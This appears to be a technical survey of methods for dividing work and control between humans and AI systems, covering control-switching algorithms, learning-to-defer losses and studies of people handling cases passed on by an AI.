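The two families of sets distinguish UCRL2-MC from UCRL2. If a human merges left and the car ends up behind a lorry, UCRL2 records only that human control in the old state led to the new one. UCRL2-MC records both that this human merged left and that merging left led to the lorry. The result of a merge doesn't depend on who made it, so the second fact also helps predict how the machine, or another human in another car, would fare.

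### What the guarantee covers

*Regret* measures the price of learning. It is the expected cost of the switching policies that the algorithm used, minus what the best switching policy would have cost over the same trips. Let $S$, $A$ and $D$ be the numbers of states, actions and drivers, and let $T$ be the total number of steps. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret of UCRL2-MC is at most

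$$\rho_1 L \sqrt{ASD\,T \log\!\left(\tfrac{SDT}{\delta}\right)} \;+\; \rho_2 L S \sqrt{A\,T \log\!\left(\tfrac{SAT}{\delta}\right)}$$

where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are constants. The left-hand term is the price of learning about the drivers, and the right-hand term is the price of learning about the environment. The corresponding bound for UCRL2 is

$$\rho L S \sqrt{D\,T \log\!\left(\tfrac{SDT}{\delta}\right)}$$

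Both bounds grow roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. But for a single team of one human and one machine, the UCRL2-MC bound is no better than the UCRL2 bound, and it is worse when there are more actions than drivers. With three actions, two drivers and about 1,900 states, it is about a quarter higher, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The advantage appears when several teams drive on similar roads and pool what they learn about the environment. For $N$ teams that each take $T$ steps, the bounds become roughly

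$$\underbrace{LS\sqrt{A\,NT} + NL\sqrt{ASD\,T}}_{\text{UCRL2-MC}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{NLS\sqrt{D\,T}}_{\text{UCRL2}}$$

The part of the bound that comes from learning about the environment now grows with $\sqrt{N}$ instead of $N$, because every car adds to the same counts. The algorithm still has to learn about each human separately, but this adds much less to the bound when there are many states. With the same numbers as before, the UCRL2-MC bound is already lower for two teams, and for ten it is less than half the other bound. The abstract of the journal version, *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team* (Balazadeh, De and colleagues, 2022), also links the better bound to having several teams.

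These formulas describe how regret grows in the long run, but they give very little information about regret over a realistic number of trips. The proof scales the costs so that no step costs more than 1, so regret can never exceed $T$. With about 1,900 states and the constants in the proof, the bound for one team stays above $T$ until the car has taken several trillion steps. Experiments are needed to show whether the algorithm learns fast enough to be useful.

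### The lane-driving simulations

Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues tested UCRL2-MC on a simulated road with three lanes, divided into cells. At each step the car moves forward one row and the driver steers left, straight or right. The cost depends on what is in the cell, and the traffic level determines how often each kind of cell appears:

| Cell | Cost | No cars | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
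|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0 | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Grass | 2 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Stone | 4 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Car | 10 | 0% | 10% | 20% |

A trip lasts ten steps. The state consists of the traffic level, the car's current cell and the three cells it could enter next. No other car moves.

The machine learned to drive on trips that began with no cars on the road. It drives almost perfectly in those conditions but has had little practice with other cars. The human drivers are simulated. Each one looks at the three cells ahead, misjudges the penalty for entering each by a random amount, and steers for the cell whose penalty seems lowest. If these errors have a standard deviation of 2, a driver choosing between clear road and grass would make the minor mistake of picking the grass about 24% of the time. A driver choosing between clear road and another car would hit the car only about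 once in 5,000 times.

One team drove 20,000 trips. In later trips, the algorithm left the machine in control when traffic was light and switched to the human when it was heavy. It switched to the human more often when human control and handovers carried no penalty. Its regret levelled off, while the regret of either driver alone kept rising at a steady rate. UCRL2 did about as well, which fits the theory for a single team.

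In another experiment, ten simulated humans of varying skill each shared a car with the same machine for 5,000 trips, and UCRL2-MC had clearly lower regret than UCRL2. This result is the best evidence for the two-layer design, and it suggests that the method suits a company with a fleet better than a person with one car.

The simulations are less informative about passing control back and forth. The traffic level has a 98% or 99% chance of staying the same from one row to the next, so it never changes in nearly nine trips out of ten. Much of what the algorithm had to learn was which driver suits which kind of trip. The simulated human also drives as well one step after a handover as ten steps after it, whereas a real person might have lapses of attention. The machine's policy stays fixed throughout.

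Some methods for switching control take the machine's confidence into account. *Traded Control of Human–Machine Systems for Sequential Decision-Making Based on Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2022) studies *traded control*, in which human and machine take turns. The system sets a boundary for the machine's autonomy and assesses credibility. It decides who gets control using a Bayesian neural network, which estimates how uncertain its own predictions are. The network does this with *dropout*, which disables different random parts of it on each run. If the predictions vary between runs, they are unreliable. Zhang and colleagues report better decisions with traded control but call the results preliminary.

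### When a takeover might not happen

All these plans assume that the human takes control when the plan requires it. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a human who tries to take over from the machine succeeds with probability $p$, because the interface may respond late or the system may not yield.

Write $v^M$ and $v^H$ for the expected future cost with the machine or the human in control, and $k$ for the cost of trying to take over. The attempt is worth making if

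$$p\,v^H + (1-p)\,v^M + k < v^M, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad v^M - v^H > \frac{k}{p}$$

Trying to switch control is worthwhile only if the saving from a successful switch exceeds the cost of the attempt divided by the chance of success. In the three-stretch example, the trip from the heavy traffic onwards costs 7 with the machine in control and 5 with the human, before the handover fee. The saving is 2 and the fee is 1.5, so the human should try to take over only if the chance of success is above 75%. At 50%, trying raises the expected cost of the whole trip from 8 to 8.5.

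The machine can also request the handover itself, in which case the model treats success as certain. If the request costs a further 0.3, the trip costs 7.8, which is better than leaving the machine in charge however unlikely an unassisted takeover would be. An agreed handover pays whenever the saving exceeds the two costs together. (The proof in *Flip-Team* compares an agreed handover with an attempted takeover but never with leaving the machine in charge, so the published rule can choose wrongly between those two.)

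The companion paper *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) uses $p$ for the likelihood that the human steps in, which would depend on things like trust and workload. A tired operator then takes over only for a larger reduction in cost than an alert operator would need. For systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, a common simplification in engineering, a designer can compute the switching rule in advance. In a drone altitude-control task, the rule led to a lower cost than permanent human control or permanent automation. Nobody has yet measured $p$ for real operators in this model, which the paper leaves to future work.

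### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

On the simulated road, hitting a stone doesn't affect how well anyone drives afterwards, but an AI agent's mistake may lead to more mistakes. For example, a coding agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, and the output of that edit can then cause it to misdiagnose the problem again. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) ask how a supervisor should divide a project with an AI whose mistakes come in clusters.

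The project is always in one of two modes. In human mode, a person directs the work with AI help and chooses how much effort to spend on checking. In AI mode, the AI works alone with almost no checking. An incident is either a false belief about the project that the AI forms or reports, or an invalid action that it attempts. In one real log, a coding agent tried to read a script from the wrong location, even though an earlier search had shown where it was. Three minutes later it reported that a piece of setup was missing, although it had already inspected the code that contained it.

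Yan and colleagues represent incidents with a *Hawkes process*, a model also used for earthquakes and their aftershocks. In their simulations, the rate of incidents of kind $i$ at time $t$ is

$$\lambda_i(t) = \mu_i + (1-e_t) \sum_{\text{past incidents}} \frac{A_{ij}}{\big(1+2\,(t-t_{\text{incident}})\big)^{3/2}}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the rate in a project without earlier incidents, $e_t$ is the checking effort (from 0 to 1), and $A_{ij}$ measures how strongly an incident of kind $j$ raises the rate of kind $i$. The base rate for false beliefs is 0.35 per unit of time. One false belief in an unchecked project raises it to 0.75 at once, and after one unit of time it has fallen back to about 0.43. If nobody checks, each incident leads directly to about half of another one in the long run. Full checking stops these aftershocks but leaves the base rate as it was.

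The supervisor controls how urgently to switch but cannot set the exact moment. Even at the highest urgency, the wait before a switch averages 0.25 time units in a project that lasts eight, so an emergency stop would need a separate mechanism. Human mode costs 3.25 per unit of time plus the cost of effort, AI mode costs 1.5 per unit of time plus the cost of its actions, and each handover costs 0.2. The objective also penalises erratic project quality.

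The supervisor's policy comes from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, combined with a memory of incidents. The memory consists of 20 counters for each kind of incident. Every incident adds one to each of its counters, which then decay at different speeds, so that some reflect the last few moments and others a longer history. The policy sees the counters but not the true incident rates. These were the scores on the full objective, where higher is better:

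| Policy | Project starts in AI mode | Project starts in human mode |
|---|---|---|
| Switching, with incident memory | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Switching, without incident memory | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| AI mode throughout | −98.1 | – |
| Human mode throughout | – | −96.0 |
| Approximate optimum with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |

With the memory, switching beat both fixed arrangements and came close to the benchmark. Without it, a project that started in human mode did worse with switching than with no switching. Switching helped there only if the policy could tell a quiet period from a dangerous one. The memory improved PPO, but when Yan and colleagues gave it to two other learning algorithms, SAC and DDPG, neither improved. The scores also come from single trained policies, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

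The share of time in human mode turned out to be very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Setting | Human share, AI start | Human share, human start |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 46.4% | 58.4% |
| Aftershocks half as strong | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Aftershocks 1.5 times as strong | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| Fixed cost of human mode 25% lower | 76.0% | 99.6% |
| Fixed cost of human mode 25% higher | 13.7% | 19.1% |
| Handover fee doubled | 43.0% | 82.5% |

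An organisation that misjudged the cost of its supervisors' time by a quarter could divide the work completely differently. Doubling the fee shows the same effect as the three stretches of road, on a larger scale. When the fee for a handover is high, whoever has control tends to keep it, so the starting mode matters more.

Stronger aftershocks led to slightly fewer incidents. In projects that started in AI mode, the average fell from 5.6 incidents at half the baseline strength to 5.1 at one and a half times the baseline, because the human spent much more time in control. A low incident count under close supervision is therefore weak evidence that the AI could safely work alone.

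Yan and colleagues tested whether the mistakes of real agents cluster like this, using 163 sessions of coding agents from five software projects. They fitted one model that used the history of incidents and another that ignored it, then compared their predictions on 78 later sessions. The model with history did better, by an amount equivalent to assigning each of the 52 incidents in those sessions about a third higher probability. They found a similar advantage in 950 runs of a benchmark for AI agents, where failures were errors such as malformed commands.

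The evidence from the coding sessions is thin. Only eight of the 78 sessions contained more than one incident, and with an earlier, smaller test set the advantage was not clearly different from zero. Mistakes may also cluster because some tasks are harder than others. A run of mistakes would then indicate a hard task, so history would still help decide when to take over. But correcting one mistake would do little to prevent the next, so checking would save less than it does in the model.

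The simulations assume that checking works and that the supervisor sees every incident as it happens. In the coding logs, however, reviewers identified the mistakes afterwards, sometimes from evidence that appeared only later in the session. A supervisor who learns of mistakes late will take over late, after more have built up. Yan and colleagues expect that such delays could make it more worthwhile to keep a human in control for longer stretches instead of waiting for signs of trouble.

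## Training an AI for the part it will handle

The threshold rule and the switching policies use an existing model without retraining it, and that model has usually been trained to do the whole job. When a person takes over some of the cases, the model only needs to be good at the rest. If a model of limited size is trained on every case, it loses some accuracy on the cases it will handle in order to do better on those left to the person.

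An extreme example is a model so simple that it gives the same answer to every case. Suppose the right answers to four cases are 0, 0, 0 and 10. The single answer that minimizes squared error is the average, 2.5. If a person then takes the fourth case, the model still answers 2.5 on the other three, at a loss of 6.25 each, although 0 would be exactly right.

### When retraining pays

Write $m_\theta(x)$ for the machine's expected loss on case $x$ when its parameters, the numbers set in training, are $\theta$. Let $\theta_0$ be the best parameters for full automation and $d$ the best triage policy for that machine. Okati and colleagues prove that some other machine would do better under triage if

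$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\nabla_\theta\, m_\theta(x)\big|_{\theta=\theta_0}\,\mathbb{1}\{d(x)=H\}\,\big] \neq 0$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ measures how the loss changes when each parameter moves slightly. At $\theta_0$ the gradients over all the cases sum to zero, because otherwise a small change in the parameters would lower the loss. If the human's cases pull the parameters one way, the machine's cases must pull equally hard the other way. Once the human takes their cases, nothing balances the pull of the machine's cases, so a small change lowers the loss on them. In the example, the fourth case pulls the answer up with a strength of 15, and the other three each pull it down with a strength of 5.

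The condition fails when the model is flexible enough to give the best possible answer to every case separately, because improving one answer then doesn't worsen another. Mozannar and Sontag make the related point that if the designer could choose any function, the best classifier would be the same with or without a human partner. Specialised training therefore helps when the model is too small, or has too little data, to handle every case well.

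### Sorting and training in turn

The best machine depends on which cases it will get, and the best triage policy depends on how good the machine is at each case. Okati and colleagues handle this by alternating between the two. They start from a machine trained on everything and repeat these steps:

1. Take a batch of training cases and sort them by the machine's loss minus the human's loss.
2. Keep the fraction $1-b$ with the lowest differences, or every case where the machine's loss is below the human's, if that is more.
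3. Adjust the machine's parameters to reduce its loss on those cases only.
4. Sort the next batch with the updated machine.

After the last round, Okati and colleagues train the classifier described earlier, which predicts who should take each new case.

If the adjustments are small enough, each round of training lowers the team's loss. The algorithm can still stop at a division that no small change would improve, even when a very different one would be better.

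Okati and colleagues first tried this on 72 artificial data points. The correct answers followed a gentle S-shaped curve on two stretches of the input range and a steep one on the other two. The machine could learn only one curve, so it could not fit all four stretches. The simulated humans were right on average but imprecise, especially on the gentle stretches. There was no limit on the share of points that could go to the humans.

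| Machine | Triage policy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to do everything | None; the machine decides every case | 0.0053 |
| Trained to do everything | Best for this machine | 0.0020 |
| Trained under triage | Best for the machine trained to do everything | 0.0031 |
| Trained under triage | Best for this machine | 0.0009 |

Given the noise levels in the set-up, people working alone would have an average loss of about 0.0038. Triage with the ordinary machine already gave a lower loss than either people or the machine alone, and training the machine for its share more than halved that loss, to 0.0009. This is close to the lowest loss possible with that division, since a machine that fitted the gentle curve perfectly and left the steep stretches to people would have a loss of about 0.00075.

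The specialised machine did worse than the ordinary one on cases it hadn't trained for (0.0031, third row). Anyone who runs such a system faces the same risk even without a change of policy, for example if half the staff are ill and their cases go back to the machine. A specialised machine could be terrible on those cases, while an ordinary one would be mediocre.

On the tweets and galaxy images described earlier, Okati and colleagues compared their method with four others. One of these trained the machine on every case and then fitted a triage policy to it, so comparing the two methods is the most direct test of specialised training. On both datasets, the lowest error across all methods and human shares came from the specialised machine and its policy. During training, the machine's losses started out similar across cases, then fell on the cases assigned to it and stayed high on those passed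 to humans.

Some of the competing methods were weak, however. The version of Raghu and colleagues' method in this test ranked cases by the machine's confidence alone, without their model of human error. Another method assumed that people are equally accurate on every case. People also had an advantage on these datasets, because each person's label helped determine the true label. When Okati and colleagues removed the cap, the triage policy gave people almost all the tweets, which left the machine little to specialise in.

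### Deferral as one more answer

Mozannar and Sontag train the machine and the triage policy as a single model. They add one output, "defer", to a classifier that chooses among $K$ answers. The model turns its scores for all $K+1$ outputs into positive shares $q$ that add up to 1, then picks the output with the largest share.

The designer wants to minimise the number of errors, but that number changes in jumps. A small change in a parameter usually makes no difference to it, so gradient-based training has nothing to follow. The usual remedy is a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function that stands in for the error count. For a case with the right answer $y$, Mozannar and Sontag use

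$$-\log q_y \;-\; \mathbb{1}\{\text{human is right}\}\,\log q_{\text{defer}}$$

The left-hand term rewards the model for answering correctly. The right-hand term rewards it for deferring, but only on cases the human got right.

Mozannar and Sontag prove that this loss is *consistent*, meaning that the model that minimises it also makes the fewest errors. The proof works out the best shares for each case. If answer $i$ is right with probability $\eta_i$ and the human is right with probability $1-h(x)$, the best shares are

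$$q_i = \frac{\eta_i}{2-h(x)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad q_{\text{defer}} = \frac{1-h(x)}{2-h(x)}$$

The denominators are equal, so the model defers exactly when the human is more likely to be right than the machine's best answer. This is the threshold rule without a cap. Suppose an image shows disease with probability 70% and the doctor reads such images correctly 80% of the time. The shares are 39% for disease, 17% for no disease and 44% for deferring, so the model defers to the doctor.

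But the proof assumes that the model can represent any function, in which case specialised training has nothing to add. For models with real limits, consistency doesn't guarantee a good division. In one experiment, Mozannar and Sontag generated 200 random problems, each with two groups of cases. The simulated human used the best possible rule for one group, and the machine could only draw a straight boundary. They multiplied the machine's reward for learning an answer by a weight $\alpha$ whenever the human got that case right. With $\alpha=0$, the machine ignored those cases, and the team was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than one with a separately trained machine. With $\alpha=1$, which is the consistent loss, the advantage disappeared because training still rewarded the machine for learning cases the human got right.

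The benefit of joint training also depends on the amount of data. Mozannar and Sontag simulated a person who recognised five of ten categories of photograph perfectly and guessed at the rest. With 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for separate models of the machine's and the human's errors. With all 50,000 images, the gain over separate models averaged only about one percentage point across simulated people of varying skill.

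On the same photographs, a system trained with an older loss function from Madras and colleagues failed because it never deferred to the human. The network's loss on its training images fell towards zero while the human's did not change, so the network always looked like the better choice. Okati and colleagues' algorithm could fail in the same way because it also compares losses on training cases. They stop training when results on separate data no longer improve, which should limit the problem.

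A more accurate team is not necessarily a fairer one. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often each system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the machine alone and 0.03 for a simulated person who was equally accurate on both groups. When separately trained models divided the tweets between the machine and the person, the gap was 0.449, about twice the machine's. Training the models jointly did not reduce this gap significantly.

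### What exact methods add

In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) built a dataset on which a human and a machine together could be right every time. One straight boundary separated the human's cases from the machine's, and a second divided the machine's cases by their correct answer. None of the earlier methods they tried, including the consistent loss and the alternating algorithm, found a pair of boundaries with near-zero error.

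The consistent loss goes wrong because it penalises the machine for not learning a case even when it defers that case. Suppose the human is right and the model puts 98% of its share on deferring and 1% on the right answer. That is a good decision, but the loss is $-\log 0.01 - \log 0.98$, or about 4.6. Splitting the share evenly between the two would lower the loss to 1.4. Mozannar and colleagues therefore move the sum inside the logarithm:

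$$-2\log\big(q_y + \mathbb{1}\{\text{human is right}\}\,q_{\text{defer}}\big)$$

The penalty for the same decision is now 0.02. When the human is right, the model can learn the answer or defer without penalty. When the human is wrong, the model has to learn the answer, as in ordinary training.

If the model can represent a pair that makes no errors, minimising this new loss finds such a pair, a property called *realizable consistency*. Mozannar and colleagues could not establish whether the loss also has ordinary consistency. The loss is not convex, so gradient descent can get stuck before reaching the minimum, although it reached zero training error in their tests with straight boundaries.

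They also show that the problem itself is hard. Even when a perfect pair of straight boundaries exists, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair that does noticeably better than a coin toss, unless NP and RP, two classes of problems that most computer scientists think are different, turn out to be the same. Finding one perfect boundary is easy when there is no human to defer to. Deferral makes the problem hard because the algorithm has to work out which cases to ignore while it learns the others.

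For datasets of moderate size, an exact method can still work. Mozannar and colleagues give each training case two binary variables: $t_i$, which is 1 if the machine would err, and $r_i$, which is 1 if the human takes the case. The machine's error counts only when the machine decides, which gives the product $t_i(1-r_i)$. Products are hard for solvers to handle, but for binary variables this one equals $\max(0,\,t_i-r_i)$, which linear constraints can express. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which commercial software can solve. Capping the human share adds one more constraint, $\sum_i r_i \le bn$ for $n$ cases, as does requiring equal error rates for two groups of patients.

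On noisy artificial data with 1,000 training cases, the best possible error was about 7.5%. The exact method had an error of 11.2%, the new loss 17.8%, and the best earlier method, the 2020 loss, 21.4%. On photographs with simulated experts, the new loss beat the next-best method by 0.8 points on average. On real human data, it did about as well as the best earlier method for each dataset.

The version for real data is also less specialised. A machine trained only to complement people can be very bad at the cases they handle, so Mozannar and colleagues mix in some ordinary training on every case and choose the proportion by testing on separate data. The network can then learn useful features from the human's cases when data are scarce, but the method loses its guarantee of realizable consistency.

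### Several people to choose from

The obvious way to handle several experts, such as the doctors in a hospital, is to give the model one extra output for each. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that the standard multi-expert losses are based on the earlier single-expert losses, so they also lack realizable consistency.

They can also fail in training, as *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) explains. The 2020 loss adds a term for each person who is right, so a case that six out of eight people get right has seven times the weight it would have in ordinary training. Cases that nearly everyone gets right are mostly easy, so training concentrates on them and neglects the ones where the choice of person matters.

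One repair rewards only the person with the highest score among those who were right. But the shares must add up to 1, so raising one person's share lowers everyone else's, including those of people who were also right. A small early lead tends to grow. A specialist who is excellent on a rare kind of case can lose their entire share because a generalist scored higher early on.

Montreuil and colleagues remove the competition. The machine's answers keep shares $p$ that add up to 1, but each person $j$ gets a separate estimate $u_j$ of the probability that they are right. For $J$ people, the loss is

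$$-\log p_y \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big[\,t_j\log u_j + (1-t_j)\log(1-u_j)\,\big]$$

where $t_j$ is 1 if person $j$ was right and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of learning about the people. For a new case, the system compares the largest $p$ with the largest $u_j$ and picks whoever has the better chance.

One test of the new method used photographs and simulated people who tended to be right on the same images. With 32 such people, the team reached 91.9% accuracy, compared with 90.8% for a machine with nobody to defer to. Teams trained with two rival losses reached 85.9% and 78.3%, worse than the machine alone. The new method also had the highest team accuracy with 5, 10 or 20 real annotators available.

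This success complicates the case for specialised training. The term in the new loss that trains the machine's answers doesn't involve the people. Apart from any layers the network's two parts share, the machine therefore learns to handle every case, much as it does when Raghu and colleagues estimate each party's errors separately. The theory behind the loss again assumes a model with unlimited flexibility. The results suggest that for a capable network and a large group of people, avoiding a badly behaved loss matters more than specialising. They are weaker evidence about small models and scarce data, where Mozannar and Sontag found the largest gains from training the two parts together.

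*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) avoids training for deferral altogether. It uses conformal prediction, a technique that turns a model's output into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The method works with any existing model and any group of experts, so an organisation could change its staff without retraining anything, but it doesn't specialise the model for the cases it will handle.

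### Learning from few human answers

All these losses require knowing whether the person was right on each training case, and expert answers are expensive. Mozannar and Sontag had labels from real annotators for 5,000 photographs but not for another 50,000. They trained a model on the small set to predict when a typical annotator would err, used its predictions in place of the missing labels on the large set, and then trained the deferral system on both sets. The model only has to predict whether the annotator would be right, because the loss doesn't depend on which wrong answer the person would give.

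The human-machine team reached 96.3% accuracy, while a typical annotator working alone reached 95.2%. The machine handled about half of the images and was right on 99.2% of them. With separately trained models, the team reached only 95.1%, no better than the annotator alone.

Later work refines both how to guess missing expert answers and how to collect new ones. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* describes a 2025 method by Nguyen and colleagues that uses expectation-maximisation, alternating between estimating the missing answers and refitting the model to them. It can also limit each expert's workload during training. In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) instead choose which cases to show the expert, to learn an accurate division from few answers.

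### Learning while the work goes on

A system can also learn while in use, even as the available experts change. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies this setting. The system sees each case and which experts are available, then answers or defers. Afterwards it learns only whether the answer it used was right and what it cost. If it sends an image to one doctor, for example, it never learns whether another would have read it correctly.

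The system sometimes picks an option at random to learn about the alternatives. It gives the results of rare choices more weight to compensate. If it had a 5% chance of asking a certain doctor, that doctor's result counts twenty times as much. The estimates are then right on average, but they vary a lot.

Dang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the regret after $T$ cases grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$. The average regret per case therefore shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/3}$, so halving it can take eight times as many cases. If one option is almost always clearly the best, the bound improves to $\sqrt{T}$, and four times as many cases are enough. The guarantee covers only linear models and compares them with the best fixed linear rule.

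They tested a variant of the algorithm on 100,000 news stories in four categories, with three simulated experts. Each expert started out perfect on two categories and guessed on the others, and their strengths and availability then changed over time. The system learned to send stories to experts who were likely to get them right, and its accuracy rose during the run. However, it used the random procedure half the time for the first 400 stories, and was still using it about 3% of the time at the end of the run. Assigning patients to doctors this way would be hard to justify in a hospital.

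Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, question whether the machine should use the expert's answer as it stands. Suppose a forecaster's predictions are 3 degrees too high on average, and random error adds 1 to the mean squared error, for an average loss of 10. If the machine's own loss is 4 and asking the forecaster adds 2, using the forecast unchanged gives a total of 12, so the machine does better alone. If the machine subtracts 3 degrees from the forecast, the forecaster's loss falls to 1 and the total to 3, so asking is better.

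The system learns the correction only from the expert answers it pays for. While the correction is still poor, the expert seems less accurate than they will once it improves. If the system stops asking for that reason, the correction never improves. The algorithm therefore estimates how much of an expert's apparent error could come from its own unfinished correction, and keeps asking while the expert might still turn out to be worth the fee. On four streams of test data, it had lower total costs than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged.

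This approach only loosely divides decisions, because the machine makes the final decision even on cases it passes to the human. It also assumes that the system eventually receives the true outcome of every case, which is realistic for weather forecasts but much less so for a diagnosis that nobody follows up.

### Training a machine to share the driving

In a chain of decisions, the machine also has to learn what to do before and after the human acts. For example, it may need to move a car into a safer lane before handing over control. In 2021, Straitouri and colleagues addressed this problem using *options*, a framework from reinforcement learning. An option is a way of acting that can run for several steps, and a higher-level policy chooses which option to use. Here the human policy and the machine policy are the two options, and the triage policy chooses between them at every step. Training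 changes only the machine and triage policies.

Write $q(s,a)$ for the expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then continuing under the triage policy. The cost of putting party $k$ in control, where $k$ is $H$ or $M$, is

$$Q(s,k) = c_c(k) + \sum_a \pi_k(a \mid s)\, q(s,a)$$

and the triage policy normally picks the party with the lower $Q$. In training it sometimes picks the other one, to gain experience. There is no separate fee for handovers, so switching costs something only if it makes the driving worse.

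One neural network, the *critic*, learns to estimate $Q$, and another, the *actor*, is the machine policy. They train in two stages.

The first stage uses only records of the human driving alone, so an untrained machine never controls the car. Training reweights the human's recorded actions. If the machine would brake in some situation 60% of the time and the human braked 30% of the time, each recorded braking counts double. A second weight corrects for the different situations the car would encounter if the human and machine shared the driving. The method works only if the human sometimes takes the actions the machine needs to learn about. If the human never brakes in a certain situation, the records contain no information about what braking there would do.

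In the second stage, the human and the machine share control, and both networks keep learning. The machine policy now learns only from steps when the machine is driving.

The tests used a version of the simulated three-lane road from the previous section, with trips of 20 steps and a view of the next six rows. The humans were simulated too. They looked only one step ahead, and each was blind to some type of obstacle. The three scenarios differed in who failed to see what, and in whose control carried a charge:

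| Scenario | Human's weakness | Machine's weakness | Charge per step of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ignores cars | Ignores grass | None |
| 2 | Ignores cars | None | 1 for the machine |
| 3 | Ignores grass, and also cars at the moment of taking over | Ignores stones | 1 for the human |

In the first scenario, sharing control led to lower penalties than having the human or the machine drive alone, and the machine drove on about 45% of steps. The second scenario represents people who want to stay in control, so it adds a penalty for every step the machine drives. The machine's share fell to about 25%, and it took over only to avoid danger. Sharing control again led to lower penalties than either driver alone.

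Straitouri and colleagues also tested a team whose machine had learned to drive alone and then stayed fixed, while the triage policy kept learning. In the first two scenarios, this team did about as well as the one with a specialised machine. Most of the benefit there came from choosing the right driver at each step.

The specialised machine outperformed the fixed one in the third scenario, where handovers changed how the human drove. In one example, the fixed machine couldn't see a stone ahead, so the triage policy gave control to the human, who overlooked a car just after taking over. The team that had trained together avoided this by leaving the machine in control one row earlier. The records from the first stage contained no handovers and so no such lapses, which could be discovered only by training under shared control. The fixed machine's team also trained this way in the second stage,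 but it could change only who drove, while the other team could also change how the machine drove.

The method might have gained more if the state had included who was driving a moment earlier as well as the obstacles ahead. Without this information, the triage policy couldn't distinguish a human who had just taken over, and might overlook a car, from one who had been driving for ten steps and would see it.

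The simulation also made learning easier than it would be on a real road. The researchers wrote the lapse into the simulated human, made it last one step, and kept it the same throughout training. In the first stage, they gave the algorithm the human's true probabilities of each action, which an engineer would have to estimate for a real driver. The second stage took 100,000 trips in each of the first two scenarios and 200,000 trips, or four million steps, in the third. That is far more than one person could drive while a machine learned to work with them. A real driver would also change over that time, perhaps by learning to trust the machine or getting out of practice. Straitouri and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

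## How people perform when they get only part of the work

Most methods so far treat the human's loss $h(x)$ as a fixed property of the case. They take it from a simulated human or from past answers, usually from people who handled every case without an AI. Under triage, people see only some of the cases and may know that a machine chose them. If this changes how well they work, the policy that looks best on past records may not be the best in practice.

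### Receiving cases from an AI

Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 196 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and airplane. Their AI followed Raghu and colleagues' approach and passed an image to a person when the person's estimated chance of labelling it correctly was higher than its own. Each participant labelled 20 images. One group received images that they knew the AI had passed on. A second group received images from the same pool but didn't know that an AI had chosen them. A control group received a random selection of all the test images.

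| Who labelled | Which images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People who knew about the AI | Passed on by the AI | 84.5% |
| People who did not know | Passed on by the AI | 83.7% |
| Control group | Random selection | 67.1% |
| AI alone | Passed on by the AI | 60% |
| AI alone | All test images | 75.8% |
| People and AI together | All test images | 80.0% |

The team did better than either people or the AI alone, even though the AI handed over only about one image in six to people (calculated from the published accuracies). *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI*, a talk on three other image experiments, also reports the best results when the AI handed over the images it was unsure about.

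Hemmer and colleagues conclude that delegation improves people's performance, but the 17-point gap between the first group and the control group comes from comparing performance on different images. The AI had picked images that people find easy. Only the two groups that received passed-on images can be compared directly, and they differed by 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. This result is still encouraging for the threshold rule, because knowing about the triage didn't make people perform worse. But neither group labeled the passed-on images mixed in with others, so the experiment can't show whether a change in the mix affects people.

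Both groups were also more satisfied with the task than the control group (about 3.6 against 3.35 on a five-point scale) and more confident in their ability to do it. Hemmer and colleagues argue that this confidence explains part of the gain in accuracy. But they measured it after the task, so people may have felt capable because they had just labelled easier images. The session took about ten minutes and required no expertise, so the study was unlikely to show effects of fatigue and could not show loss of skill.

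### What people know about a case

When an AI defers a case to a person, the system can present the case like any other, or add that the AI deferred, what the AI would have answered, or both. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) compared these four options. The task was to decide whether a photograph from an automatic camera in the Serengeti contained an animal. The AI deferred on the roughly 1% of images whose scores fell in a range where it was unreliable. Each of 198 people recruited online judged 80 deferred images, 20 under each option.

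| | AI's answer hidden | AI's answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | about 56.6% |
| "AI deferred" | 61.9% | about 59% |

(The figures in the right-hand column follow from averages in the paper.)

When the AI's answer was hidden, telling people that the AI had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took the message as a sign that the image was difficult and concentrated harder, but the study didn't measure effort.

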